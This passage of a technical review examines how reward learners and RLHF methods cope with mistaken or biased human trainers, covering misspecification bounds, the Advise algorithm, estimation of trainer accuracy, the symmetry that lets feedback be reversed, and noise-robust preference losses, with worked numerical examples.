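Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a different source of evidence, which is how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. Her reasoning differs between the two cases even though her action is the same. Using this evidence would still require assuming which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob.

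### How accurate the assumptions need to be

Researchers usually assume *noisy rationality*, meaning that people choose better options more often and that their errors are random. The Bradley-Terry formula applies this assumption to choices between two options. When such an assumption is false, the model of the person is *misspecified*. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every realistic model of human behaviour is misspecified to some extent, so the practical question is how much misspecification a learner can tolerate.

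*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a pessimistic answer and an optimistic one. The pessimistic answer is a theorem for tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. It shows that an error in the learner's model of a person, however small, can lead the learner to infer a badly wrong reward, with a squared error of more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but oddly favours the exact actions that appear in the data. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist.

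The optimistic answer is a limit on the error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

The error in the model is the average difference between what the person does and what the model predicts, over the situations she meets. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that if raising some part of the reward makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues found a three-by-three grid where this condition fails, though it seems natural.

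For a person with false beliefs about how the world works, they also show that the error in the model is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in her beliefs) / (1 - γ)²

where γ is a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count. Elfie's game has four moves, a largest reward or penalty of 100 and a γ of 0.9. A trainer who wrongly believes in a one-in-three chance of slipping has a belief error of 2/3 on the measure that the formula uses. The limit is then about 53,000, many times more than the error could possibly be. The formula therefore can't reassure anyone about the fearful trainer. It is useful mainly because it shows that the limit shrinks in proportion to the error in beliefs.

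Hong and colleagues' experiments fit the optimistic answer. In one experiment, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad, and the learner had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers gradually changed the learner's model of the players from a near-perfect pilot to a program that imitated them. As the model improved, the error in the inferred position fell, and there was no sign that a small remaining mistake in the model caused a large error. The test was easy in one respect, because the learner had to infer only one number.

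Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic, concluding in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure error. Hong and colleagues compare the numbers that define two rewards. By that measure, a reward of +0.01 per move is almost identical to one of -0.01, yet the first favours the longest route and the second the shortest. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that is zero only when two rewards rank every possible policy in the same order. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that nobody knows how often log-concavity holds.

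Skalse and Abate's measure is better because it is based on how the learner will act. Hong and colleagues concede that better measures than theirs exist, and warn that anyone relying on their limit when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it. But the two papers disagree mostly about small errors. The fearful trainer's error is large, and in the example above it turned the penalty for a move into a reward.

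In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (*Human irrationality*, 2021) found that a learner that knew what kind of bias a person had could infer her reward fairly well, and that some biases even made this easier. Assuming noisy rationality when the person had some other bias did far more damage to the inference than the bias itself. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes she can see both concludes that the nearby reward must be nearly as good. A mistaken trainer can therefore still provide useful information if the learner knows what her mistake is.

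### Small tilts survive averaging

Many mistakes bias feedback much less than the fear of slipping does. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through a small one. Suppose raters normally split evenly between two equally good answers, but in a fifth of the comparisons they are under strain, which raises their chance of choosing the more comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The overall tilt is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, so the comforting answer wins 53% of the time.

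A reward model that fits these votes exactly will put the comforting answer ahead by

log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12

An engineer with a hundred comparisons would not notice a tilt to 53%, because chance alone often moves the result by five points. With about 1,100 comparisons, 53% is two standard errors from an even split, but by then it looks like a real preference. If the same tilt appears across many prompts, the reward model can learn to score comforting language slightly higher in general.

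Reinforcement learning can then enlarge the effect. Engineers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write its strength as λ. If training reaches its optimum, a reward difference of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12/λ). If λ is 1, the odds rise by 13%. If λ is 0.1, they more than triple, and an even split becomes roughly 77 to 23. Actual training may not reach the optimum, so these figures only illustrate how a weak penalty magnifies a small error.

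This arithmetic applies to any consistent bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider biases caused by *rater state*, which includes a rater's mood and attention while working. They suggest that raters under sustained distress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. The distress could come from upsetting prompts in the comparison task or from other work, such as labelling violent material for the same contractor.

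The paper proposes a way to audit this effect but does not measure it, and the figures of a fifth and 15 points are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, and the paper acknowledges that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. It makes five predictions, including that a rater's preference for validating answers will grow with exposure to distressing content, and that affected models will be unusually warm on prompts about crisis or loneliness but not on neutral ones. Only companies with records of individual raters can test the prediction about exposure. Outsiders can test the prediction about warmth on public models, but a positive result could also mean that a company made its model warm on purpose.

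If the effect exists, ordinary retests could easily miss it. A rater who sees the same item again during a stressful shift will probably give the same answer, because she is still stressed. A retest on a calmer day would be more likely to detect the effect.

### Adjusting for bias one response at a time

If a learner can't assume that all errors are random, it could try to identify the answers that a bias has probably affected and give them less weight. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by changing a number called β in the Bradley-Terry formula:

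P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-β(r(A) - r(B))))

β represents how reliably people choose the answer with the higher reward. When it is near zero, the formula treats a choice as almost a coin toss, so the choice barely affects the scores. Engineers normally use the same β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model to estimate D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice, and then set

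β = 1/(1 + exp(-k(θ - D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls.

In the Linda problem, a well-known example of bias, people read about a woman who was a politically active student. Most say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Suppose three raters make this error and one answers correctly, and the language model gives the wrong choice a D of 0.9 and the right choice a D of 0.1. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, each wrong choice gets a β of 0.018 and the right choice gets 0.98. If the two answers start with equal scores, each choice influences training in proportion to its β, so the one correct rater outweighs the other three combined by about 18 to 1.

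Lowering β for everyone would weaken all four choices equally, so the wrong answer would still lead by three to one. Lowering it for every rater who sees a tricky question would also discard the rater who avoided the trap, so Horter and colleagues judge the chosen response as well as the question.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. They paired the correct answer to each question with one that reflected a bias, and marked the biased answer as preferred in a fixed share of the comparisons, without collecting feedback from people. They then trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train a language model. The larger set, CogBias, covered 29 biases. Before this training, the language model answered 42.4% of the CogBias test questions correctly.

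| Biased choices for each correct choice | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β set for each response |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| **3** | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| **5** | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased choices for each correct one, the standard method taught the model to give the biased answer almost every time. Other fixed values of β did no better, nor did random values. The new method raised accuracy above its starting point even though most of the feedback was wrong, and it had no significant effect on a separate truthfulness test. A second language model also improved, from 45.8% to 60.0%. On the smaller set of questions, the new method reached 49.2% accuracy, compared with about 10% for the standard method. This was 8.3 points higher than the untrained model, but the difference was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

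The gains depend on a judge that can recognise the biased answer. Each comparison contained one correct answer and one biased answer, so a judge that could spot the bias could usually identify the correct one. For the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 points higher than with standard training. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

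The judge made systematic errors of its own on CogBias, and for some biases it tended to pick the wrong answer as the biased one. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the judge's verdicts. They also chose k and θ using questions with known answers. An engineer would need a similar set of examples and would have to know which biases to include.

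Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model discount people's stated preferences also risks paternalism. They answer that they discount preferences only where psychologists have studied the bias for decades. That is a reasonable defence for the Linda problem, where logic determines the right answer, but it would be much weaker for questions of taste or value.

The fearful trainer would be hard to catch with this method. Choosing a detour around slippery ground is rational, so her answers show none of the familiar signs of cognitive bias. The judge would have to know that the ground was stable to know that she was wrong.

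## Learners that discount contradictory feedback

Advise, an algorithm that Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, counts the trainer's verdicts on each action without first deciding which to believe. It then converts the count into a probability that the action is right, using a parameter C for the trainer's accuracy, which is the probability that any one verdict is right. Contradictory verdicts cancel, and the learner then relies on its own experience, but repeated verdicts add up even if they are wrong.

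### Turning verdicts into a probability

Suppose a trainer has called an action "right" u times and "wrong" v times. If the action really is right, each "right" had probability C and each "wrong" had probability 1 - C, so the probability of her record is proportional to

C^u × (1 - C)^v

If the action is wrong, "wrong" is the accurate verdict and the exponents trade places:

C^v × (1 - C)^u

Advise gives the two possibilities equal chances before the trainer says anything. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is right is then the first expression divided by the sum of both. Dividing top and bottom by C^v × (1 - C)^v gives

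P(action is right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 - C)^d)

where d = u - v, her approvals minus her disapprovals.

Under this rule, the odds that the action is right are (C / (1 - C))^d, so when C is 0.8, each approval multiplies the odds by 4 and each disapproval divides them by 4. The table shows what a learner that assumes C = 0.8 concludes from different records of feedback.

| Verdicts on one action | d | Probability that the action is right |
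|---|---|---|
| **5 approvals, 5 disapprovals** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **3 approvals** | 3 | 0.985 |
| **10 approvals, 7 disapprovals** | 3 | 0.985 |
| **7 approvals, 3 disapprovals** | 4 | 0.996 |
| **2 approvals, 8 disapprovals** | -6 | 0.0002 |
| **10 disapprovals** | -10 | 0.000001 |

The careless trainer from the shortcut example, who is right 70% of the time, typically gives the safe shortcut seven approvals and three disapprovals. Her mistakes cancel some of her correct verdicts, but the learner still reaches the right answer. A trainer who is right only 20% of the time typically gives a correct action two approvals and eight disapprovals, and the learner becomes almost certain that the action is wrong. The fearful trainer disapproves of the shortcut all ten times, so the learner estimates the chance that it is correct at about one in a million.

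When a trainer's verdicts on an action split evenly, they have the same effect as no feedback, but the learner trusts the trainer's other verdicts as much as before. A trainer who was right 80% of the time would split a hundred verdicts evenly about once in 60 billion attempts, so such a split is overwhelming evidence that C, the probability that a verdict is right, is not 0.8. A learner with C fixed at 0.8 cannot use this evidence. If the same trainer then approves of another action three times, the learner still gives that action a 0.985 probability of being correct.

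The rule also multiplies the probabilities of separate verdicts, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, note that this is an approximation, because a person who misjudges a case once may be more likely to misjudge it again. The approximation is very poor for the fearful trainer. If all her later verdicts repeat her first, ten disapprovals are no more informative than one, and the learner should set the probability that the shortcut is right at 0.2 rather than one in a million.

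### Several actions, and the learner's own experience

Pac-Man has four moves to choose from. Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer has exactly one of them in mind as the right move in each state, so approval of one move is evidence against the others. The probability of a move a is then proportional to

C^(d for a) × (1 - C)^(sum of d for all other moves)

Removing the factor that all the moves share leaves (C / (1 - C))^(d for a), the same odds as before. If a trainer with C = 0.8 approves of "up" three times and says nothing about the other three moves, the weights are 64, 1, 1 and 1. "Up" then has a probability of 0.955, a little less than the 0.985 it would have with only one alternative.

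Meanwhile, the learner also plays the game and collects points. It uses a method called Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how many points each move will eventually bring and how uncertain that estimate is. By sampling from these estimates many times and counting how often each move comes out best, the learner gets its own probability that each move is right. Advise multiplies the two sources together:

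probability of choosing a ∝ (probability from play) × (probability from feedback)

C therefore determines how many trainer judgments it takes to outweigh the learner's own experience. Suppose the learner can take either the shortcut or the detour, and its experience gives the shortcut a 99% probability of being the better choice. If C is 0.8, four disapprovals of the shortcut reduce that probability to 28%. If C is 0.55, ten disapprovals reduce it only to 93%.

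In principle, a learner can recover from bad feedback, because it keeps collecting points after the trainer leaves. Recovery may be slow, since a learner that almost never tries the shortcut collects almost no points from it. If the trainer stays, she may also condemn the shortcut again each time the learner tries it.

### Tests with simulated trainers

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a program in place of a human trainer so that they could set the accuracy and frequency of the feedback exactly. They labelled the best move in every state by hand and had the program give the wrong feedback with probability 1 - C.

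They compared Advise with three methods that first convert "right" and "wrong" into positive and negative numbers. *Reward shaping* adds these numbers to the game's points. *Action biasing* adds them only when the learner is choosing a move. *Control sharing* sometimes chooses the move from the feedback alone. The table shows how much the trainer helped over 300 games of Pac-Man, as a share of the maximum possible score. Zero means the learner did as well as it would have alone, and a negative number means it did worse.

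| Trainer's verdicts | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always right, on every move** | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| **Always right, on 10% of moves** | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| **Right 80% of the time, on half of moves** | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | -0.18 |
| **Right 55% of the time, on every move** | -0.01 | -0.33 | -0.47 | -2.87 |

The original table lists the numerical settings for rare feedback with the label "reduced consistency", and vice versa. The labels are probably correct, since they match the paper's discussion.

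Advise was the only method that did little harm when the verdicts were nearly random, though it was not always the best method. With C at 0.55, each verdict changes the odds by a factor of 1.22, so the trainer has little influence on the learner. In Frogger, a game about crossing a road, Advise scored 0.45 with perfect feedback, and the next best method scored 0.16.

The comparison favours Advise, because Griffith and colleagues gave it the true value of C. They tuned the other methods on perfect feedback and kept those settings for the harder tests. They acknowledge that other settings might have worked better, and they tested some for action biasing. In Pac-Man, a large bonus for approved moves helped when the trainer was right 80% of the time. When she was right 55% of the time, it hurt performance badly, and the best bonus was zero. So the right settings for the other methods also depend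 on the trainer's accuracy, but these methods have no parameter that represents it directly.

Griffith and colleagues then tested Advise with wrong values of C, the assumed probability that the trainer's feedback is right. The trainer was actually right 80% of the time. With C set to 55%, Advise learned barely faster than it would have without feedback, but with C at 100% it learned faster than with the correct value. The researchers conclude that engineers should aim for the closest overestimate of C, but warn that too high a value can lead to a worse policy when feedback is rare.

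This advice would be risky with a mistaken trainer, because at C = 1 a single net disapproval rules a move out completely. In these tests, every trainer was right at least 55% of the time and the errors were random, so more feedback could always correct them. Griffith and colleagues argue that with any C other than 0.5, enough feedback will identify the best policy with certainty. That is true if the errors are independent and the learner knows C, but the fearful trainer's errors are not independent, and few engineers could know C.

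### Human trainers did better than a consistent program

Cederborg and colleagues tested the method with 26 volunteers, applying the two-way formula to each move separately and setting C at 0.7. The volunteers played Pac-Man for five minutes and practised giving feedback. They then watched videos of games on two boards, pressing one button for a correct action and another for a bad one. For each volunteer, a learner played 1,000 games guided by that person's feedback, which stayed fixed. A program that had learned one reliable way to win also generated feedback on the same videos.

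| Source of feedback | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 426 | 354 |
| **Program** | 444 | 372 |
| **Volunteers** | 462 | 413 |

Learners did better with the volunteers than with the program, which surprised the researchers. They explain that the program marked a move as bad whenever it differed from its own winning strategy, even if the move was part of another way to win. The volunteers recognised several good strategies.

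The program is therefore a mild example of a consistent but mistaken trainer. Its feedback was never contradictory, and it was correct in dangerous positions where only one move could escape the ghost. Yet the program improved the score only half as much as the volunteers did on one board and less than a third as much on the other. Its errors may not explain the whole gap, because it also gave no feedback on moves that were absent from its training.

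The published margins of error are too small, because they were calculated as if 30 runs with the same person's feedback were 30 independent observations. Counting each volunteer once would give margins of roughly 6 points on the first board and 22 on the second. The volunteers led the program by more than that, 18 and 41 points, so the result probably isn't luck. But the experiment doesn't show how accurate the volunteers were, because the researchers chose 0.7 as a plausible value for people who are often wrong but still useful, rather than estimating it from the verdicts.

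The volunteers gave no verdict on about 30% of moves, and the learner did better when it counted silence as approval, even for people who had been told that silence would mean disapproval. This may be more because most moves in the videos were good than because people meant silence as approval. The researchers had played the games themselves, and marking every move as good also worked better than marking every move as bad.

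### How much bad advice a learner can take

A trainer can also tell the learner what to do next. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, studied this kind of advice with a simulated robot that wipes a table and moves a cup out of the way. The robot earns 1 point for finishing and loses 0.01 for each other step. If it makes a serious mistake, such as trying to pick up the cup while already holding the sponge, it loses 1 point and the attempt ends. The trainers were programs that had already learned the task.

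The researchers varied the accuracy of the advice and the learner's *obedience*, the probability that it follows a suggestion when it gets one. With advice on a quarter of the steps, they found:

- At 75% or 80% accuracy, learners did little better than they would have done alone.
- At 95%, they did about as well as learners with perfect advice.
- At 25%, learners that followed only a quarter of the suggestions did much better than those that always obeyed.
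- With perfect advice, even learners that followed only a quarter of the suggestions did much better than learners without a trainer.

Even when advice is right 80% of the time, one bad suggestion can ruin a whole attempt. A fully obedient learner that gets such advice on a quarter of its steps receives a bad suggestion on 5% of them, so a run of 20 steps has about a 64% chance of including at least one. If the advice is 95% accurate, that chance falls to 22%. Advise reduces this problem by accumulating verdicts before it becomes confident, whereas the obedient learner acts on each suggestion immediately.

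Giving more advice didn't make up for its poor quality. At 75% accuracy, rewards tended to fall slightly as advice became more frequent. Lower obedience protected the learners from bad advice, but it made them ignore good advice just as often. Cruz and colleagues suggest that obedience could instead start high and fall as the learner gains experience.

Newer studies often test only advice that is mostly right. For example, *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) uses advisors that are right 100% or 90% of the time. Such tests can show whether a method withstands occasional errors, but not how it handles a trainer who is usually wrong.

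### Estimating the trainer's accuracy

Engineers rarely know C in advance. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) extended Advise so that the learner estimates C while it learns and can combine feedback from several trainers.

Their method is *expectation-maximisation*, a standard technique for estimating two unknown things that depend on each other. The learner could easily calculate C if it knew which actions were right, and it could easily work out which actions were right if it knew C. It knows neither, so it starts with C = 0.5 and alternates between two steps:

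1. Using the current C, combine the verdicts with its own experience to get P, the probability that the action is right.
2. Using P, set C to the expected share of verdicts that were right: (P × approvals + (1 - P) × disapprovals) / (all verdicts).

Suppose a trainer has approved of the shortcut twice and disapproved of it eight times, and the learner's own play makes it 95% sure that the shortcut is right. At C = 0.5 the trainer's feedback gives no information, so P starts at 0.95. The second step gives C = 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.23. The learner now estimates that the trainer is wrong more often than right, so it treats her disapproval as evidence for the shortcut. P then rises above 0.9999 and C settles at 0.20.

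The next table repeats the calculation with different levels of experience. The trainer's verdicts are the same in every row.

| Probability from play that the shortcut is right | C after one round | Final C | Final probability that the shortcut is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 0.23 | 0.20 | above 0.9999 |
| **55%** | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.9998 |
| **50%** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| **45%** | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.0002 |
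| **5%** | 0.77 | 0.80 | below 0.0001 |

If the learner has no experience favoring either side, it cannot learn anything from the trainer, however consistent she is. But even a slight lean can grow into near-certainty, because each round's estimate of C strengthens the belief that produced it. This is dangerous early in training, when a lean may reflect a few lucky games. Yamagata and colleagues reduce the danger by averaging the estimates of C over many situations, giving more weight to situations with more verdicts and larger estimated values. Because these values start at zero, the earliest estimates have little influence.

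A test of the method used the small Pac-Man game and eight simulated trainers, whose accuracies were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. Each trainer judged a fifth of the moves. Over 2,000 games, the learner's estimates of C, each trainer's accuracy, all moved towards the true values. The learner did better than one that had no trainers and one that assumed C = 0.8 for every trainer.

In separate tests with one trainer at a time, a trainer who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80% of the time. If the learner has an accuracy figure of 20% for a trainer, it can reverse every verdict, and the reversed verdicts are right 80% of the time. By the same reasoning, a trainer who was always wrong would be as informative as one who was always right. Trainers became more useful as their accuracy moved away from 50% in either direction. By the standard measure of information,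 one verdict from a trainer who is right 80% or 20% of the time carries as much information as nearly 40 verdicts from a trainer who is right 55% of the time.

This works only if the learner finds out what kind of trainer it has. When Yamagata and colleagues fixed C at 0.8 and varied the trainer's true accuracy, they found a "severe impact" on performance. A trainer who is right 40% of the time is close to useless, and a learner that knew this would mostly ignore her. But suppose the learner assumes C = 0.8 and she gives a correct action her typical four approvals and six disapprovals. By the formula, the learner will then conclude that the action has a 94% chance of being wrong. For a trainer who is right 20% of the time, the figure is 99.98%.

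### Why feedback alone cannot show who is wrong

The middle row of the previous table, where the learner has no experience and learns nothing, reflects a symmetry in the formula. If an action is right and the trainer's accuracy is C, the probability of u approvals and v disapprovals is proportional to C^u × (1 - C)^v. If the action is wrong and her accuracy is 1 - C, the probability is

(1 - C)^v × C^u

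The two expressions are equal, and this holds for every action the trainer has judged. A learner can therefore swap right and wrong for every action, replace C with 1 - C, and explain all the feedback exactly as well as before. The feedback alone can't distinguish an accurate trainer from one who is wrong as often as the accurate trainer is right.

More feedback cannot settle which explanation is right, because each new verdict fits both equally well. If a trainer contradicts herself half of the time, her C must be near 0.5, and the learner will discount her feedback. A trainer who never contradicts herself must have a C near 0 or 1, so the learner will either trust her completely or reverse everything she says. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more general version of this problem, in which a reversed reward and a reversed planner cancel out.

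The learner needs an outside standard to choose between the two explanations, and Yamagata and colleagues' method uses the game's points. If moves a trainer calls bad keep winning games, she is probably wrong, and the learner can reverse her judgments on moves it has little experience with. A modest amount of outside evidence can therefore make a lot of feedback usable, provided the trainer is wrong in the same way throughout.

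Knowledge of the task's structure can sometimes take the place of points. Suppose a trainer judges each of Pac-Man's four moves ten times, approving three of them eight times each and rejecting the fourth eight times. If the learner knows that exactly one move is right, the most likely explanation by far is that the trainer is usually wrong and the rejected move is the right one. But that knowledge, like points, is an outside standard, because it doesn't come from the feedback. It also wouldn't help the learner detect a trainer who rejected the right move and approved only one wrong move, because her verdicts would fit the rule that only one move is right.

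A robot faces a similar problem when it sees a person's signals but does not know what they mean. In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), a robot can detect that someone is pointing but must learn which action the gesture refers to. It checks the results against a reward function, evaluative feedback or both. Evaluative feedback is a weaker check because the robot must assume it already knows which signal means "right". The survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes learners that estimate the task and the meaning of a teacher's signals together.

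Preference comparisons have the same symmetry. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each person a trust value α in place of Horter and colleagues' β in the Bradley-Terry formula. Unlike β, α can be negative, in which case the learner reverses the person's choices. Changing the sign of every score and every α leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but a learner with the reversed scores would pursue the opposite of what people want.

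This method has no task reward to determine the sign, so Hosseini and colleagues rely on a majority. Training starts with equal trust in everyone and no difference between the scores, so the first adjustment follows what most people prefer. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable people and one who reversed her preferences, the learner found the correct sign every time. When three people reversed their preferences and only one was reliable, it trusted the three, reversed the reliable person's preferences, and found the wrong sign every time. Both outcomes fitted the comparisons equally well.

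An outside standard can also be wrong. Yamagata and colleagues point out that a low estimate of C may mean that the trainer is unreliable or that the engineers got the reward wrong. Suppose the engineers of a cleaning robot forget to subtract points for broken cups. A trainer who condemns every fast, careless wipe would seem wrong, and the learner could start to treat her objections as encouragement. Using the reward to judge trainers is most questionable when engineers don't trust the reward they can write down, which is often why they turn to human feedback.

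### A successor that keeps track of its doubts

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which shares two authors with the expectation-maximisation paper, replaces the single best guess for C with a range of possible values and their probabilities. This helps when a trainer has given only a few verdicts, since a single guess could easily be far off. The outside evidence again comes from the learner's own policy, which is the starting point for estimating which actions are right.

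The researchers tested simulated trainers in Pac-Man whose true accuracy, C, was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. Learners that estimated C did well with all four trainers, while learners that assumed it was 0.8 did poorly whenever that was wrong. The best result came from a learner that correctly assumed 0.8, so setting C works better than estimating it when an engineer already knows the value.

The paper also adds a way for the learner to ask about the actions it is least certain about. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, learners had to keep a virtual patient's blood sugar in a healthy range by giving insulin. Without feedback, a learner kept a virtual adult in that range 60.6% of the time during training. Feedback on randomly chosen actions raised the figure to 80.4%, and feedback on the actions it was least certain about raised it to 88.6%. A virtual child and adolescent also benefited.

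This way of choosing questions may make a mistaken trainer harder to detect. The learner asks about the actions for which it has the least evidence of its own, so it is least able to notice a wrong answer. If the trainer is equally accurate everywhere, the learner can still judge her by the cases it understands better. But if she makes most of her mistakes in cases the learner understands less well, it may trust her most on the questions she is most likely to get wrong. The paper tests only simulated trainers with a fixed accuracy, and says that any real application would need tests against adversarial ones.

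### A trainer with one blind spot

All these versions of Advise use one C for each trainer, averaged over everything she judges, so good judgement elsewhere gives a trainer's mistakes more weight. When the shortcut is the fearful trainer's only mistake in ten kinds of situation, her C is 0.9. A learner that estimates C perfectly divides the odds of the shortcut by 9 each time she condemns it. Three condemnations reduce a 99% confidence in the shortcut to 12%. Without any outside evidence, ten would leave it about one chance in 3.5 billion of being right, compared with one in a million when the learner assumed C = 0.8.

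Concentrated gaps of this kind can arise naturally. Cruz and colleagues compared a trainer that had almost always used the shorter way to clean the table with one that had practised both ways about equally. The first trainer earned more reward in its own training, a total of 333 points compared with -13 for the second. But it had never visited many of the situations on the longer route, so it had no basis for giving advice there. Learners advised by the second trainer improved faster and earned more reward.

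Hosseini and colleagues' signed trust value would not solve this problem either. When they simulated a person who reversed some of her preferences at random, the learner gave her a trust value near zero or slightly above, without estimating which of her answers to reverse. A person who was wrong about one subject and right about the rest would also get a single value for all of them.

Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for different groups of situations, which they say could reveal a trainer who is unreliable only in some of them. Their method already calculates a separate C for each action in each state before averaging. A learner with enough experience of stable ground would estimate a C near zero for the shortcut.

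But a separate C for each group needs separate outside evidence, because the symmetry applies within each group. A learner with a single C can check a trainer's feedback in familiar situations and then use her feedback in new ones. If the shortcut has its own C, the learner has to try the shortcut often enough to find out whether the trainer is right about it, and by then it has little need for her feedback there.

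## Filtering preference data for wrong labels

Engineers training a chatbot's reward model usually have no score, such as points in a game, to check preference labels against. They often can't take a majority vote either, because many preference datasets contain only one label per comparison. They can still check how well each label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. Methods that do this handle doubtful labels individually, while other approaches remove inconsistent raters or weight raters by reliability.

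### Allowing for random flips

The simplest method assumes that raters choose between two answers as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, and that random slips, such as clicking the wrong button, then reverse a fixed share e of their choices. Let s be the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers answer A. The dataset can name A as the winner in two ways. Either the rater preferred A and recorded it correctly, which has probability (1 - e)s, or she preferred B and slipped, which has probability e(1 - s). The probability of a label for A is therefore

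P = (1 - e)s + e(1 - s)

Training then proceeds as usual, except that the loss for a label is -log P instead of -log s.

Suppose raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, and a fifth of the labels are then flipped. A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the labels. The standard method fits the 74% directly and puts A 1.05 points ahead. The flip-rate method attributes part of the disagreement to flipped labels, recovers the original 90%, and puts A 2.2 points ahead.

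Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows why random flips do limited damage:

P - 1/2 = (1 - 2e)(s - 1/2)

If e is below one half, then 1 - 2e is positive, so P is above one half exactly when s is. The answer that raters prefer still gets most of the labels, but flips shrink its lead. To compensate in a close comparison, an engineer needs about 1/(1 - 2e)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many when a fifth of them flip and 100 times as many when 45% do. At e = 1/2 the labels contain no information, and above that the other answer gets most of them.

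The standard method would also find the right winner given enough labels for each comparison. The flip-rate loss is more useful when labels are scarce, because it reduces the influence of unlikely labels on training. Suppose the model currently scores B 3 points above A, but the label says A is better. The standard loss pushes the scores towards the label with a force of 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. The flip-rate loss with e set to 0.1 pushes with a force of only 0.26, which falls to 0.05 if B is 5 points ahead. It is a consistency filter because it treats a label that strongly contradicts the model as a probable mistake.

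*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) handles random flips differently. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the paper proposes a DPO loss that removes the effect of flips on average. The usual way to do this is to give each label a weight of (1 - e)/(1 - 2e) and the opposite label a weight of -e/(1 - 2e), where e is the fraction of labels that are flipped. If a fifth are flipped, the weights are 1.33 and -0.33. Suppose A is the true winner and eight of ten labels favour it. The total weight for A is 8 × 1.33 - 2 × 0.33 = 10, and the total for B is 2 × 1.33 - 8 × 0.33 = 0, the same as if all ten labels had been correct. This method doesn't identify which labels are wrong. The paper reports that, in tests on film reviews and on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, its loss withstood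 noisy labels better than ordinary DPO and several heuristic methods.

Both losses require a value for e. An engineer can estimate it from comparisons where one answer is plainly better, since nearly all the wrong labels there should be slips. An estimate that is too high exaggerates the scores. In the example, if a tenth of labels flip, A wins 82% of them. An engineer who assumes a fifth will calculate that raters prefer A 103% of the time, and training will keep pushing the two scores apart because no gap between them can produce that figure.

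### Where the flip-rate argument fails

The argument holds only if errors are a minority in every region of the data and do not depend on the content of the answers.

An average error rate, like the fearful trainer's C of 0.9, can hide a region where most labels are wrong. Suppose 70% of labels are flipped on one difficult subject that makes up a tenth of the data, and 10% are flipped on the rest. The overall rate is 16%, which looks safe. But on the difficult subject, an answer that well-informed raters would prefer 90% of the time gets only 34% of the labels. Correcting for the overall rate lowers its estimated share to 26%, which makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

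Errors that depend on content can reverse a result even when few labels are wrong. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a short answer and 45% a long one, but a fifth of those who prefer the short answer choose the long one because it looks more thorough. If nobody makes the opposite mistake, 11% of the labels are wrong and the long answer wins with 56%.

### An experiment with random and "systematic" noise

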